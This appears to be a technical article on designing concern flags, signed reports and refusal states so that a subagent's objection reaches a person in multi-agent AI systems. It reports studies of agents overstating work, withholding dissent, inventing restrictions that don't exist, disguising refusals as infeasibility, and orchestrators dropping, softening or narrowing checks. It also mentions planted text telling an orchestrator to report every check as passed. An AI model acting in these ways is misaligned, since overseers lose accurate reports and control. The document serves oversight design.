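# Pass-through concern flags and tamper-evident subagent reports

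## How a subagent's concern reaches a person, and where it gets lost

Pass-through concern flags and tamper-evident reports are safeguards for work shared by several AI models. A concern flag is a structured record of one model's refusal, warning or doubt, separate from its ordinary output. A pass-through flag reaches a person in that model's own words, whatever the other models write. A tamper-evident report may still be changed after it is written, but a check will reveal the change. Both safeguards address a weakness in a common arrangement, in which the person in charge reads one final report written by a single model.

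The orchestrator is the model that divides a job, assigns the parts to other models and writes the final report. A subagent does one assigned part and reports to the orchestrator. The harness is the ordinary program code that runs the models, passes their messages and calls their tools. The accountable person orders the work and answers for its result, but can't sensibly answer for an objection that never reached them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that every agent needs an identifiable party who answers for its actions and for the business process it carries out.

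### One report, from subagent to person

Suppose a company's data manager asks an AI system to delete 12,000 inactive customer accounts. The orchestrator splits the job among three subagents. Subagent A lists the accounts, subagent B checks the list against the rules on how long the company must keep records, and subagent C deletes the accounts. B finds that 340 of them are under legal hold, which means the company must preserve them because they may be evidence in a lawsuit or investigation. B refuses to approve the list. C deletes all 12,000 anyway, and the orchestrator's report to the manager reads "12,000 inactive accounts removed; checks complete."

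Every word of that report is defensible, since the accounts are gone and B did complete its check. But the manager cannot learn from it that B found problems with deleting 340 accounts, about 3% of the list, or that C could have deleted the other 11,660 without trouble. Reports that overstate success are fairly common. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate collection of 339 claims where a user challenged the agent and it conceded the point, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

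Anthropic's documentation for developers who build agents on its Claude models describes how a subagent's report reaches the orchestrator in a real product. The orchestrator starts a subagent by calling a tool with a written prompt. An ordinary subagent sees none of the earlier conversation, but the orchestrator can also start a fork, which begins with a copy of it. Both kinds work in a separate conversation, where their tool calls and results stay, and only the final message goes back to the orchestrator. The harness scans that message for text that imitates its own control tags or a new turn in the conversation. It escapes such text with a backslash and sometimes adds a warning line above the message, but it never removes or rewords what the subagent wrote.

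So B's refusal reaches the orchestrator whole, but it can be lost at the next step, because the orchestrator "may summarize it in its own response". A developer who wants the subagent's text word for word has to ask for that in the prompt, and no code enforces the request. The harness labels the output of a subagent that ran out of turns as partial, and it never delivers an API error as a result, but both provisions apply only to runs that broke off. An objection at the end of a completed run is passed on as ordinary prose. The harness also saves each subagent's transcript in a separate file, so B's original words can still be read there.

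### Five points of failure

B's concern can fail to reach the manager in five ways, and they call for different repairs.

| Point of failure | In the account deletion | Design that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Never raised | B overlooks the legal holds, or sees them and approves the list | A concern field that B must fill in even when it has no concern; a second writer, meaning a process outside the harness that keeps its own record of the run; planted test concerns |
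| Recorded wrongly | B refuses in prose, but the task's status reads "completed" or "failed" | Typed fields, and a rejected state: a task status meaning that the agent decided not to do the task |
| Dropped | The orchestrator receives the refusal and leaves it out | Delivery outside the orchestrator's prose; an append-only log, from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed; a check of the summary against the record |
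| Altered | The refusal becomes "some accounts may merit review" | Delivery in B's own words, with a signature that exposes any change |
| Arrives unread | The flag reaches the manager among hundreds of others, or after C has finished | A display that asks for a disposition, the recorded decision on a flag; a harness that fails closed, stopping C when that decision is missing |

A concern cannot reach a person if B never reports it, and this can happen in several ways. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a task in which a model reviewed a mathematical proof with one defective step. Models that certified the proof restated the bad step in corrected form, without flagging the change, and reported that they had checked the argument line by line. Social pressure can also keep agents in a group from raising concerns. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026),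 in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, list withholding dissent among four behaviours that researchers repeatedly observe in language-model agents, and found that discussion helped more once they told the agents not to do it. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined models' internal representations and found that agents that gave in to a majority still represented the premise of their original answer while stating the majority's, though this does not prove that they believed it.

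Wrong records often come from a mismatch between a record's text and its fields. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different people or organisations. In one kind of inconsistent filing, an agent named the right computer in the text of an incident record but entered a decoy in the field that the evaluators scored. Some customer-service agents logged a task as pending because a tool "did not issue records", though they had not yet called the tool. A program that reads only the field would get both cases wrong.

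An orchestrator can drop a concern without considering it. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that lead agents routinely submitted their final result before the agents they had contacted replied, and did so more often in larger teams. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a website's policy stopped a subagent from opening a page. The orchestrator saw only final answers, so it never learned of the obstacle and kept sending requests that the policy blocked. Another orchestrator wrote "Subagent is wrong" and overruled, from memory, a subagent's correct answer that a novel had come out in 2016.

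Reid and colleagues say that concerns reach people but go unread because agents decide faster than human reviewers can scrutinise. A concern can also arrive too late, since the manager can do little about a flag that appears after the deletion. In Anthropic's product, subagents run in the background by default, and the orchestrator waits when its next action needs their report. Unless a developer settles the matter beforehand, the orchestrator must therefore decide whether C's deletion needs B's report.

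### How much the handoffs lose

Researchers have measured dropping and altering most closely, though seldom with refusals. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) gave two language models 100 variants of a bank's customer checks for money laundering and sanctioned persons. They ran every variant in three arrangements. In the first, a single model did all the work in one loop. The second was a pipeline of three stages, each of which saw only the summary from the stage before. In the third, an orchestrator assigned work to subagents with limited tools and received only their written reports. Each case included a fact that changed the right decision, such as a hidden owner whom the bank had to screen. Li and Wang counted how often a component discovered the fact but the handoffs failed to carry it to the component that had to act.

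On Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, the orchestrator with subagents lost 22 of 26 facts (85%) that had to cross two boundaries between components. The pipeline lost 9 of 16 (56%), and the single loop lost none of 16 because it has no handoff in which to lose them. On gpt-4.1-mini, the single loop lost 0 of 27, the pipeline lost 1 of 30, and the orchestrator with subagents lost 1 of 18.

The 85% reflects lost findings, including findings in a subagent's report to the orchestrator. It does not reflect instructions lost on the way down to the subagents, because every component had the bank's full policy text. B's discovery of 340 accounts under legal hold is this kind of finding, but B also refused, and the experiment did not track refusals or objections. Li and Wang also did not test frontier models, and the small losses on gpt-4.1-mini suggest that the effect depends heavily on which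 model writes the summary.

On Qwen2.5-32B, the orchestrator with subagents found decisive facts in 27 of 100 runs, against 16 for the single loop, so giving up delegation would mean finding decisive facts less often. Omissions from the handoff caused both missed and false alarms. The system raised no alarm when the handoff left out the hidden owner, but it raised a false one when the handoff left out the birth date and nationality that cleared a customer whose name resembled a politically exposed person's. Telling the orchestrator to err on the side of caution would address only the missed alarms.

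The best evidence on whether current models pass caveats upward comes from *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 120 real inquiries by British parliamentary committees and rewrote one claim from each of two witnesses to include two limitations, such as a small sample or a provisional status. A model acting as committee chair then wrote the report. An average of 47% of the claims cited in the reports lost both limitations across eight models, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 65% for GLM-5.3-Flash. A prompt that spelled out the chair's duties lowered the average to 33% but did not change Claude Opus 5's rate.

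These rates are more useful for comparing models than as absolute figures, because three human annotators who labelled a sample put the loss anywhere from 14% to 85%. The rates also exclude claims that a report never cited, which made up more than half of the claims under the plain prompt. In a companion test, models acting as conference chairs sided with a majority of vague reviews against one specific dissenter in 48% of decisions, compared with 31% who reached the same verdict without seeing any reviews. B is in the dissenter's position because A and C report no trouble.

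A concern can also be passed on in a weakened form. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewing model finds that a document must not be sent because its security approval is missing. The handoff describes the approval as a formality, and the next model acknowledges that it is missing but asks to send the document anyway. Across a set of synthetic office tasks, direct transmission preserved every such block, while repeated summarising weakened or lost 97% of them. In a set of damaged handoffs, restoring the full description cut the rate of forbidden actions from 85% to zero. The recipient was another model, so the experiment doesn't show how a manager would read "some accounts may merit review".

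Information also gets lost on the way down, from orchestrator to subagent. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) records 29 of 292 software builds (9.9%) in which the orchestrator had a detail that its coding subagent needed but never passed it on.

### Accidental loss and deliberate tampering

The manager sees the same clean summary whether the orchestrator dropped B's refusal while summarizing or changed it on purpose. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separate these cases because the remedies differ. Loss can happen without an adversary, because a summary has to leave something out. Tampering is when some party deliberately changes the content. For example, someone might plant a line of text in a customer's record that instructs the orchestrator to report every check as passed.

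Structure helps prevent loss because a program can detect an omission. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a travel assistant that passes a request to a booking agent. If the request is free text, the missing departure airport goes unnoticed and the agent books a flight from the wrong city. If it is a form, the airport field is empty, so the agent asks before booking. Similarly, if B's report has fields for its decision and the number of accounts affected, the harness can copy both without a model rephrasing them, and can reject a report that lacks either.

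The measurements mostly agree. In tests by Sun and colleagues, summaries that kept the fields weakened 28% of the blocks, compared with 97% for repeated summarising, but the two procedures also differed in framing, so the fields may not account for the whole difference. However, Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a typed format did no reliably better than free text. A model can still fill in a form badly, which helps explain that result. The gain is surest where code carries the fields onward and checks them.

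A form does little against tampering. If an orchestrator replaces "rejected, 340 accounts" with "approved, 0 accounts", the record still passes every format check. The system also needs integrity protection, which shows whether the text is still what B produced. Unlike a form, integrity protection doesn't catch missing information, so an incomplete record passes as easily as a complete one. When Chen and colleagues signed a user's requirements on their way down to subagents, the signatures exposed changes in transit but not mistakes made before signing.

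### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing even one character in practice gives a different one. Nobody knows a feasible way to construct two different texts with the same hash under a sound modern formula. If the manager has the hash of B's report from a source the orchestrator cannot access, the manager can recompute the hash from the report received and see whether the text has changed. This check doesn't work with a hash that travels with the report, because whoever rewrites the text can compute a new hash to match.

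Digital signatures close that gap with a pair of keys, two long numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Working out the private key from the public one would take an infeasible amount of computing.

To sign a report, a program combines the text with a private key to produce a signature, a short string sent with the report. Anyone with the public key can then check whether the signature matches the text. If someone changes 340 to 34, the check fails, and nobody can make a new signature that passes without the private key. In a routine control, Chen and colleagues found that, as expected, all 900 one-byte changes to signed records failed verification, as did all 600 signatures made with another agent's key. A valid signature shows where a text came from and that it is unchanged, but not that it is true.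 Nor can signatures reveal that a whole report is missing, because there is then nothing to verify.

All of this rests on the usual assumption, which Chen and colleagues state outright, that the harness code is trustworthy and the models are not. Any model may be mistaken or may be following planted text, while the code that signs, checks and halts a run does what its programmers wrote. The private keys therefore stay with the harness and never appear in a prompt. In the account deletion, the harness would sign B's message on arrival, before the orchestrator reads it, because the signature has to expose any rewriting by the orchestrator. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, signed on the orchestrator's behalf and left a compromised orchestrator outside their threat model. Signing doesn't protect against whoever controls the harness, since they can sign anything. An orchestrator with permission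 to run commands on the machine that stores the keys may be able to do the same.

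## What a concern flag should say

A useful concern flag gives the manager enough information to decide what to do without reading B's whole transcript, and gives the harness something to act on before the manager has read anything. A signature protects B's words even if they are vague. If B writes "some issues found", the manager receives exactly those words but still can't tell how many accounts have a problem or whether C should stop.

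B's flag could look like this in JSON, a text format that pairs each value with a field name so that programs can read it:

```json
{
  "flag_id": "flag-B-001",
  "task": {
    "id": "retention-check",
    "assigned_to": "subagent B",
    "instruction": "Check these 12,000 accounts against the record-keeping rules. Approve the list for deletion if it complies."
  },
  "statement": "I do not approve this list. 340 of the 12,000 accounts are under legal hold, so the company must keep them. I found no problem with the other 11,660.",
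  "evidence": [
    {
      "source": "legal hold register",
      "check": "Looked up all 12,000 account numbers",
      "result": "340 accounts have a hold in force"
    }
  ],
  "affected_items": {
    "count": 340,
    "checked": 12000,
    "file": "accounts_on_hold.csv",
    "file_sha256": "5d1f0c7a9e3b48266fb2d4e8017c95ab3e60f1d27a84c9be15f36d08a2b7e4c9"
  },
  "kind": "full_refusal",
  "severity": "high",
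  "action_requested": "Take the 340 accounts off the list and send me the remaining 11,660 for approval.",
  "pause_dependent_work": true
}
```

### The fields and their reasons

The harness should fill in the identifier and the task, because it knows both and B could get them wrong. The identifier ties the manager's decision to the right flag. If the harness numbers flags in order, a gap also reveals a missing flag. To correct a flag, B should raise a new flag that names the original, so the original stays readable.

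The task field includes the instruction exactly as B received it, because the orchestrator wrote that instruction and may have narrowed it. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this in Reboot, a system in which an orchestrator directs subagents that translate programs from C into Rust. In one run on a 23,000-line program, the orchestrator stopped following its instructions and asked the checking subagents to validate only the tests that the translation already passed. A clean report from those subagents could be accurate but nearly worthless, and a reader would need to see the orchestrator's request to notice.

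B writes the statement, and the harness copies it unchanged. B should state its conclusion bluntly, because vague wording can fail even when it arrives intact. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gave models notes that contained a private fact and varied only the wording of the restriction on it. GPT-5-mini disclosed the fact in 35 of 48 outputs when the note advised it to "use discretion", compared with 44 when there was no restriction. A polite request to consider not disclosing the fact cut the count to 6, and a plain statement that it was confidential cut it to 2. Two open models showed the same sharp drop. These results are relevant to concern flags because the orchestrator and C, which read the flags, are also models.

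The evidence field is there because agents sometimes report restrictions that don't exist. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, examined the summaries that long-running agents write for their successors to replace most of their history. Two AI readers confirmed that 1.2% of one open model's summaries and 2.4% of another's contained restrictions with no basis in the record. They read only summaries that a set of rules had selected, so the true rates may be higher. Most of the unsupported restrictions in the development data followed the agent's own earlier reasoning that an action needed approval.

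The same experiment suggests a simple remedy. The original prompt told agents that some actions need approval, without explaining which. When Chu replaced that sentence with one about where requirements come from, the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new task templates, while requests for approvals that the rules did require barely changed. B's prompt should therefore name the legal hold register and the record-keeping rules as the sources of valid requirements, and B should record which of them it consulted.

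The harness can check some evidence mechanically. When Chen and colleagues had an orchestrator extract a user's requirements, their harness discarded any item whose supporting quotation did not appear word for word in the request. A concern flag that misquotes its source may still describe a real problem, so the harness should deliver it and mark the evidence as unconfirmed rather than discard it.

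The flag identifies the affected items so that the manager can continue the harmless part of the job. It gives the number of accounts with a problem and the number B checked, because 340 out of 12,000 is a different finding from 340 out of the first 500. A list of 340 account numbers is too long for the flag, so the flag points to a file and includes the file's hash. Without the hash, the flag would still appear valid if someone replaced the file.

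B's request for action is a sentence for the manager, while the pause field is a true or false value for the harness. B can't name C's task, because an ordinary subagent sees only its own prompt, but the harness can identify every task that depends on B's and hold them all. If B leaves the field out, the harness should treat it as true.

The order of the fields also matters, because a model writes its output from start to finish. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) recommends asking a model that grades transcripts to explain itself before it gives the grade. This advice is about graders, but it suggests that B should likewise write the statement and evidence before the kind and severity.

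### Six kinds of concern

The kind field tells the manager and the harness what sort of response the flag needs.

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | The subagent declines the decision or action that the task asked for | B will not approve the list of 12,000 accounts |
| Partial refusal | The subagent does part of the task and declines the rest | B approves 11,660 accounts and refuses 340 |
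| Warning about completed work | The subagent finished, then found a problem with the result | C deletes the accounts, then finds that some belonged to active customers |
| Doubt | The subagent can't tell whether something is wrong | B finds a hold with no end date and can't tell whether it still applies |
| Blocked | The subagent could go on if someone removed an obstacle | B has no access to the legal hold register |
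| Infeasible | The subagent believes that nobody could do the task as stated | Two record-keeping rules contradict each other, so no list satisfies both |

B's flag is a full refusal because B had to approve or reject the list as a whole. If B's task had allowed it to approve accounts one by one, the same finding would have been a partial refusal, and C could have started on the other 11,660 accounts immediately.

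Reboot has no status for a subagent's refusal. After each attempt, a subagent reports DONE, MORE_WORK, BLOCKED, INFEASIBLE or ERROR. The paper's table lists an agent "unwilling to work" under BLOCKED, and the orchestrator normally responds to BLOCKED by suggesting a next step. Under this scheme, if B refused, the orchestrator would normally respond by encouraging B to try again.

Reboot treats INFEASIBLE claims more carefully, always sending them to the user, whether or not they are true, because they may call for a clarification or a design decision. In one translation, a subagent wrongly concluded that it could not eliminate the remaining unsafe code. The rule still worked, because the claim reached a user who could judge it. The user disagreed and proposed another approach.

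The rule is weaker in practice because another model, acting on the user's behalf, receives every escalation first and forwards only those it can't resolve. Across six translations, it settled 96 of 125 escalations and forwarded the other 29. It is meant to handle routine problems such as formatting errors and temporary network faults, so it may rarely have settled a claim of infeasibility. Still, a concern channel shouldn't let a model decide which flags the manager sees.

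Claims of infeasibility also need checking because some of them are refusals in disguise. Dubois and colleagues investigated why agents had scored unexpectedly low on a set of 40 hacking exercises. They found agents that declined key steps as too dangerous or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" caught a few of these cases and missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways. The researchers then had a model read whole transcripts and sort them into four categories:

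- no refusal, where the agent earnestly tries to solve the task;
- partial refusal, where it shows some refusal but makes meaningful progress;
- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without openly refusing;
- critical refusal, where it refuses persistently and never attempts the task.

When the researchers checked the results, they noticed that some agents had given up, claiming that the exercise was unsolvable or that the computer environment was faulty. They widened the definition of indirect refusal to include abandoning a task as unsolvable. On 400 samples, the automatic labels matched a researcher's 99% of the time, so a second model can often recognise avoidance from the transcript.

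A flag can include facts that expose a subagent avoiding a task without admitting it. If B reports a task as infeasible, the evidence field should list what B tried and what stopped it, so that the manager or another model can compare this account with B's transcript. Adding "indirect refusal" as a kind of flag wouldn't work, because a subagent that hides its refusal is unlikely to pick that label.

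### Refusals, errors and empty results

A harness usually retries after an error. Reboot, for example, resumes or restarts a subagent that reports ERROR. If, in the account deletion case, the harness recorded B's refusal as an error, it would restart B or give the check to another model, perhaps until some run approved the list. The manager would see at most a technical fault.

An empty result is more dangerous because nothing looks wrong. Suppose B is supposed to return a list of accounts to keep, and the harness stores an empty list when B declines to answer in that form. The next program interprets the empty list as "no accounts to keep", and C deletes all 12,000.

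Protocol designers have made the same distinction. A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, has separate states for rejected and failed tasks, and a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, has separate DENY and ERROR records. The harness also must not record a refusal when B crashes, because the manager would then credit B with a judgement it never made. The simplest safeguard is for the harness to write all error records and for subagents to write all flags.

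The APIs for current models already separate refusals from errors. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* announced a separate refusal string in 2024, so that a developer's code can detect a refusal without interpreting the model's prose. The Structured Outputs feature makes a model's output follow a format the developer defines, which a refusal may not fit. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, still lists detectable safety-based refusals among the feature's benefits. In OpenAI's Java library, the refusal object has a type and an explanation.

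Anthropic marks a refusal in the field that records why a response ended. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, every successful response has this field, and its usual value means that the model finished naturally. The value "refusal" means that Claude declined, and the documentation distinguishes it from errors, which are failures to process a request. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, since Claude 4 this value appears in streamed responses when classifiers that screen for possible policy violations intervene. It comes with an explanation and a category, which Anthropic's Ruby library defines as the policy area that triggered the refusal.

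B's refusal would probably trigger neither marker. B objects because of the company's legal duties, not because the request breaks OpenAI's or Anthropic's safety policies. It states its refusal in a complete answer, so the interface records a normal finish. Even when a marker appears, the explanation is free text, with no fields for the affected accounts, the evidence or a request to pause C.

Partial refusals are even harder to detect from outside. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published with GPT-5 in 2025, describes training models to help as much as safety allows instead of refusing outright. A model trained this way may leave something out and otherwise answer normally. A marker for whole refusals could miss the omission, so the subagent has to report it.

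Anthropic advises reading the details of a refusal and retrying on a fallback model. That makes sense in a chat product, where a classifier may have stopped a harmless question. But in a delegated job, the second model's answer can replace the first model's refusal and leave no record of it. The harness should write a flag before it retries, then deliver that flag with the second model's output.

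### Fixed categories, free text and severity

Typed fields do not preserve meaning by themselves. The finding that Chen and colleagues cite on this point comes from Wang, Goyal and colleagues, who wrote 36 scenarios in which one agent's notes contained facts along with limits on their use, such as "for the coordinator only". A model turned the notes into a handoff in one of several formats. A second model then scored each limit: 1 if it survived intact, 0.75 if the handoff paraphrased it, 0.35 if the handoff weakened it and 0 if it was absent. The averages for three of the formats were:

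| Handoff format | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.976 | 0.781 | 0.939 |
| Typed JSON fields | 0.938 | 0.834 | 0.847 |
| Text template with fixed sections | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.941 |

Typed JSON did worse than free text on two models and better on one. Much of the loss came from models rewording the notes as they converted them into fields. On Qwen3-32B, the share of limits that survived intact fell from 78% in free text to 56% in JSON, while the share that was paraphrased rose from 21% to 38%. Few limits were missing altogether in either format.

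Fields work much better when their contents are correct. In a later test, the researchers wrote the permitted audience for each fact into a typed field by hand. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B then disclosed nothing they shouldn't have in 48 outputs each. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the field, disclosures rose to 44 and 38, respectively. The test concerned privacy rather than objections to a task, but the lesson also applies to B's flag. B should fill in the fields itself, since it found the problem, and code should copy them from then on. Having the orchestrator fill in the fields from B's prose would bring back the step that caused the rewording.

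A flag needs both a fixed category and free text. Code can use a category to count refusals or stop C, but it can't reliably do either from a paragraph. Categories fail on concerns that nobody foresaw, and a subagent can pick the wrong one. Dubois and colleagues suggest including an "other" option with an explanation, which can reveal cases that the designers missed. If B picks "doubt" but writes "I do not approve this list", the manager should go by the statement. A harness that can't resolve the mismatch can still limit the damage by holding dependent work after any flag if the next step is irreversible.

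Severity is harder to assign, because no one in the chain has all the facts when B raises the flag. B has its own findings but may not have been told that C is about to permanently delete the accounts. The orchestrator has the plan, but if it set the severity, it could keep the flag from being noticed by rating it low. The manager should decide the severity but has to notice the flag first.

A workable division is for B to propose a level and for a fixed rule in the harness to raise it when a dependent step can't be undone. The rule should never lower a level. The manager can change the level in either direction, and the harness keeps B's original level next to the new one. The orchestrator can add a comment in a separate field.

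The scale should be short and define each level. Dubois and colleagues warn that models grading on a scale sometimes cluster their answers at particular values, such as the extremes, and that their stated confidence can be unreliable. In the account deletion case, "high" could mean that continuing may cause permanent harm, "medium" that someone could repair the damage with effort, and "low" that the manager should know but need not change anything.

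Even a well-chosen label has little effect inside prose that another model will summarise. When Wang, Goyal and colleagues marked the same limits as instructions instead of context, survival scores changed by about 0.07 at most, and sometimes fell. A "high" rating helps when code reads it and puts C's task on hold.

### Why the field may stay empty

All of this assumes that B raises a flag, but B can easily skip an optional field. Wang, Goyal and colleagues reviewed 40 handoffs that agents wrote from notes about sensitive facts, using a prompt that didn't mention privacy. Almost all of the handoffs passed on the facts, but only 3 included any language limiting how the next agent could use them. The agents could have added a caution in every case, but they had no instruction to do so.

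The arrangement of the group may also matter. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) tested groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents with a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no hierarchy. In one task, an automated facility pressed the agents into increasingly abusive demands. Groups with a hidden orchestrator used the fewest protective words. When every agent also had detailed ethical instructions, subagents under a hidden orchestrator averaged 24 protective words each, against 26 under a visible leader and 31 for agents with no hierarchy.

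This is weak evidence that hidden orchestrators silence concerns. Subagents under the hidden orchestrator also spoke 14% fewer words in public than agents with no hierarchy, which may explain part of the gap. The study tested one model in this comparison and counted keywords without systematically checking that they measured protective behaviour.

In a second task, the groups reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. Keyword scoring counted every group, whatever its structure, as having found at least one, but it also registered a hit in all 60 reviews of a specification with no planted errors. Words tied to the two technical errors were several times more common when the errors were present, so the agents probably noticed them. For a designer, the study supports at most the easy precaution of telling B in its prompt that an orchestrator exists and that a person will read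 B's concerns.

OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 to write a "confession" after its main answer, reporting how well it had followed its instructions (Joglekar et al., 2025, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*). They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and that reward did not affect the reward for the main answer. When the main answer contained a lie or left out a shortcoming, the model often admitted it in the confession. A concern field that B completes after its report has the same layout, but adding the field to an ordinary model doesn't give it the training that rewarded honesty.

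If subagents can read one another's reports, silence from several of them is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because agents sometimes give in to a majority, as in the *Silent Dissent* experiments. When three concern fields are empty, one subagent may have omitted a concern and the other two may have copied it. Each subagent should therefore answer before it sees what the others wrote.

### An explicit "no concerns"

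Every subagent should have to report whether it has concerns, even when it has none. The harness can add a seventh value, "none", to the kind field and reject any report that omits the field. If B still doesn't answer after a second request, the harness should fail closed and tell the manager that B did not respond. The manager can then distinguish a subagent that reported no concerns from one that never answered.

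A bare "none" is too easy to write and an empty field can't be tested, so B should also fill in the evidence and the number of accounts it checked. If B writes "No concerns; looked up all 12,000 accounts in the legal hold register", someone can check the record of its tool calls and see whether it looked up only 500 accounts or never opened the register.

The question should be neutral, such as "State any concern about this task, or state that you have none." Pressing B for problems may lead it to invent some, like the unsupported restrictions that Chu found, and a manager who receives many false alarms will soon skim the real ones. The harness can require B to answer but can't ensure that the answer is true, so B can still fall into the habit of writing "none" at the end of every report, whatever it found.

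## Rejection as a task state in agent protocols

A concern flag is easiest to require when one company writes the harness for every model in the job. But B might be a compliance agent that a law firm runs on its own servers. The manager's company then can't dictate the form of B's report or read B's transcript. It receives only what the protocol between the two systems carries, so the protocol needs a way to express a refusal.

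Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 for agents built and run by different organisations. The developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support the protocol and that the project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026.

### Tasks, messages and artifacts

In the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the client requests work and the remote agent does it. One program can be both. The orchestrator is a remote agent when it receives a request from the manager's software to delete 12,000 accounts, and a client when it sends B a request to check the list.

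A task is one unit of work with its own identifier and state. The manager's request starts a parent task at the orchestrator, and the orchestrator's requests to A, B and C start three child tasks. A2A doesn't use the terms "parent" and "child", and its task records have no field for a parent task, so the orchestrator's harness has to track which tasks belong to which job.

A message is one turn in the conversation about a task, such as an instruction or a progress update. An artifact is an output of the task, such as A's list of accounts. The client sees the messages, the artifacts and the task's state, but A2A doesn't require B to reveal its memory, tools or reasoning.

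### The nine states

Version 1.0 defines nine task states. Their full names begin with TASK_STATE_, which the table leaves out.

| Group | State | Example from the account deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Running | SUBMITTED | B's server has acknowledged the list, but B hasn't started |
| Running | WORKING | B is looking up account numbers |
| Interrupted | INPUT_REQUIRED | B finds a hold with no end date and asks whether it still applies |
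| Interrupted | AUTH_REQUIRED | C asks for a person's approval before it deletes anything permanently |
| Terminal | COMPLETED | A delivers the list of 12,000 accounts |
| Terminal | FAILED | The legal hold register crashes halfway through B's check |
| Terminal | CANCELED | The manager calls off the job while B is still checking |
| Terminal | REJECTED | B won't approve the list, because 340 accounts are under legal hold |
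| Neither | UNSPECIFIED | The client can't tell what state B's task is in |

An interrupted task can resume once the client supplies what the agent needs, but a terminal task can't restart, and a client that sends it another message gets an error. If the manager wants B to look at the remaining 11,660 accounts, the orchestrator has to begin a new interaction. According to *Life of a Task*, a page of the A2A documentation, the client can reuse the context identifier that groups related tasks and refer to the original task. This suits a refusal because B's later approval of a shorter list doesn't overwrite its rejection of the full one.

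REJECTED means the agent "has decided to not perform the task", according to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data types. The agent can decide this when the task arrives or later, if it finds that it can't or won't continue. FAILED means the task ended with an error, so a harness can sensibly retry a FAILED task but not a REJECTED one.

CANCELED usually records a decision by the client, whereas REJECTED records one by the remote agent. Cancelling is also an unreliable way to act on a refusal, because the remote agent only attempts to cancel the task, and C may have finished deleting by the time the request arrives. The harness should therefore wait for B's answer before it sends C the task.

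B could also use an interrupted state to ask, "340 accounts are under legal hold; should I approve the list anyway?" That keeps the task open, but it turns a refusal into a question, and the client that answers may be the orchestrator. Who answers depends on how the developer sets up the client. AG2's *Advanced*, a documentation page for an open-source agent framework, describes a client that passes such questions to a developer-supplied function, which can put them to a person. The question then stays out of the final response text, so someone who reads only that text won't know B asked.

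Some cases are less clear than the table suggests. B finished looking up all 12,000 accounts, so a developer could reasonably record its task as COMPLETED and put "not approved" in the result. A program that reads only the state would then treat B's refusal like A's success. To prevent this, the developer should specify in B's instructions that a task ends as REJECTED if it includes an approval and B withholds it.

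### From FIPA's "refuse" to A2A 1.0

Agent protocols distinguished refusal from failure long before language models. A 2002 standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, defines message types for software agents, including "refuse" and "failure". An agent sends "refuse" to decline an action and give a reason, and "failure" to report that it tried and did not succeed. An agent that receives a "refuse" may conclude that the sender hasn't done the action and considers it infeasible.

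In FIPA's standard exchange for requests, the agent first refuses or agrees, and after agreeing it reports either a result or a failure. B would fit badly into that sequence, because it found the legal holds only by doing the check. A2A's REJECTED covers an agent that decides against a task after starting it. However, FIPA's "refuse" always has a place for the reason, even if the sender can fill it with an empty formula, while A2A lets an agent reject a task without giving a reason. A2A's designers may have arrived at the distinction independently, so FIPA is a precedent but not necessarily the origin.

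A2A had a rejected state within four months of its launch. The archived version 0.2.1 of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, which preceded the 30 July 2025 release of version 0.3, already contains "rejected" and "auth-required" and classes "rejected" as terminal. Ghumare, however, lists REJECTED and AUTH_REQUIRED among the changes in version 1.0.

Version 1.0 changed the spelling from "rejected" to TASK_STATE_REJECTED and improved the definition. The older text describes a task that ended "due to rejection by remote agent" and adds that the accompanying message may contain error details, so a developer could easily read rejection as another sort of error. The newer definition makes clear that the agent decided to reject the task.

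### Where B should put its reasons

From the state alone, the manager's software could determine that B refused, but not that the problem concerns 340 accounts. A2A allows a message alongside the state but doesn't require one for a rejection. The rule for AUTH_REQUIRED is stricter. An agent that asks for permission must explain what it needs, unless the two sides have agreed on the details some other way.

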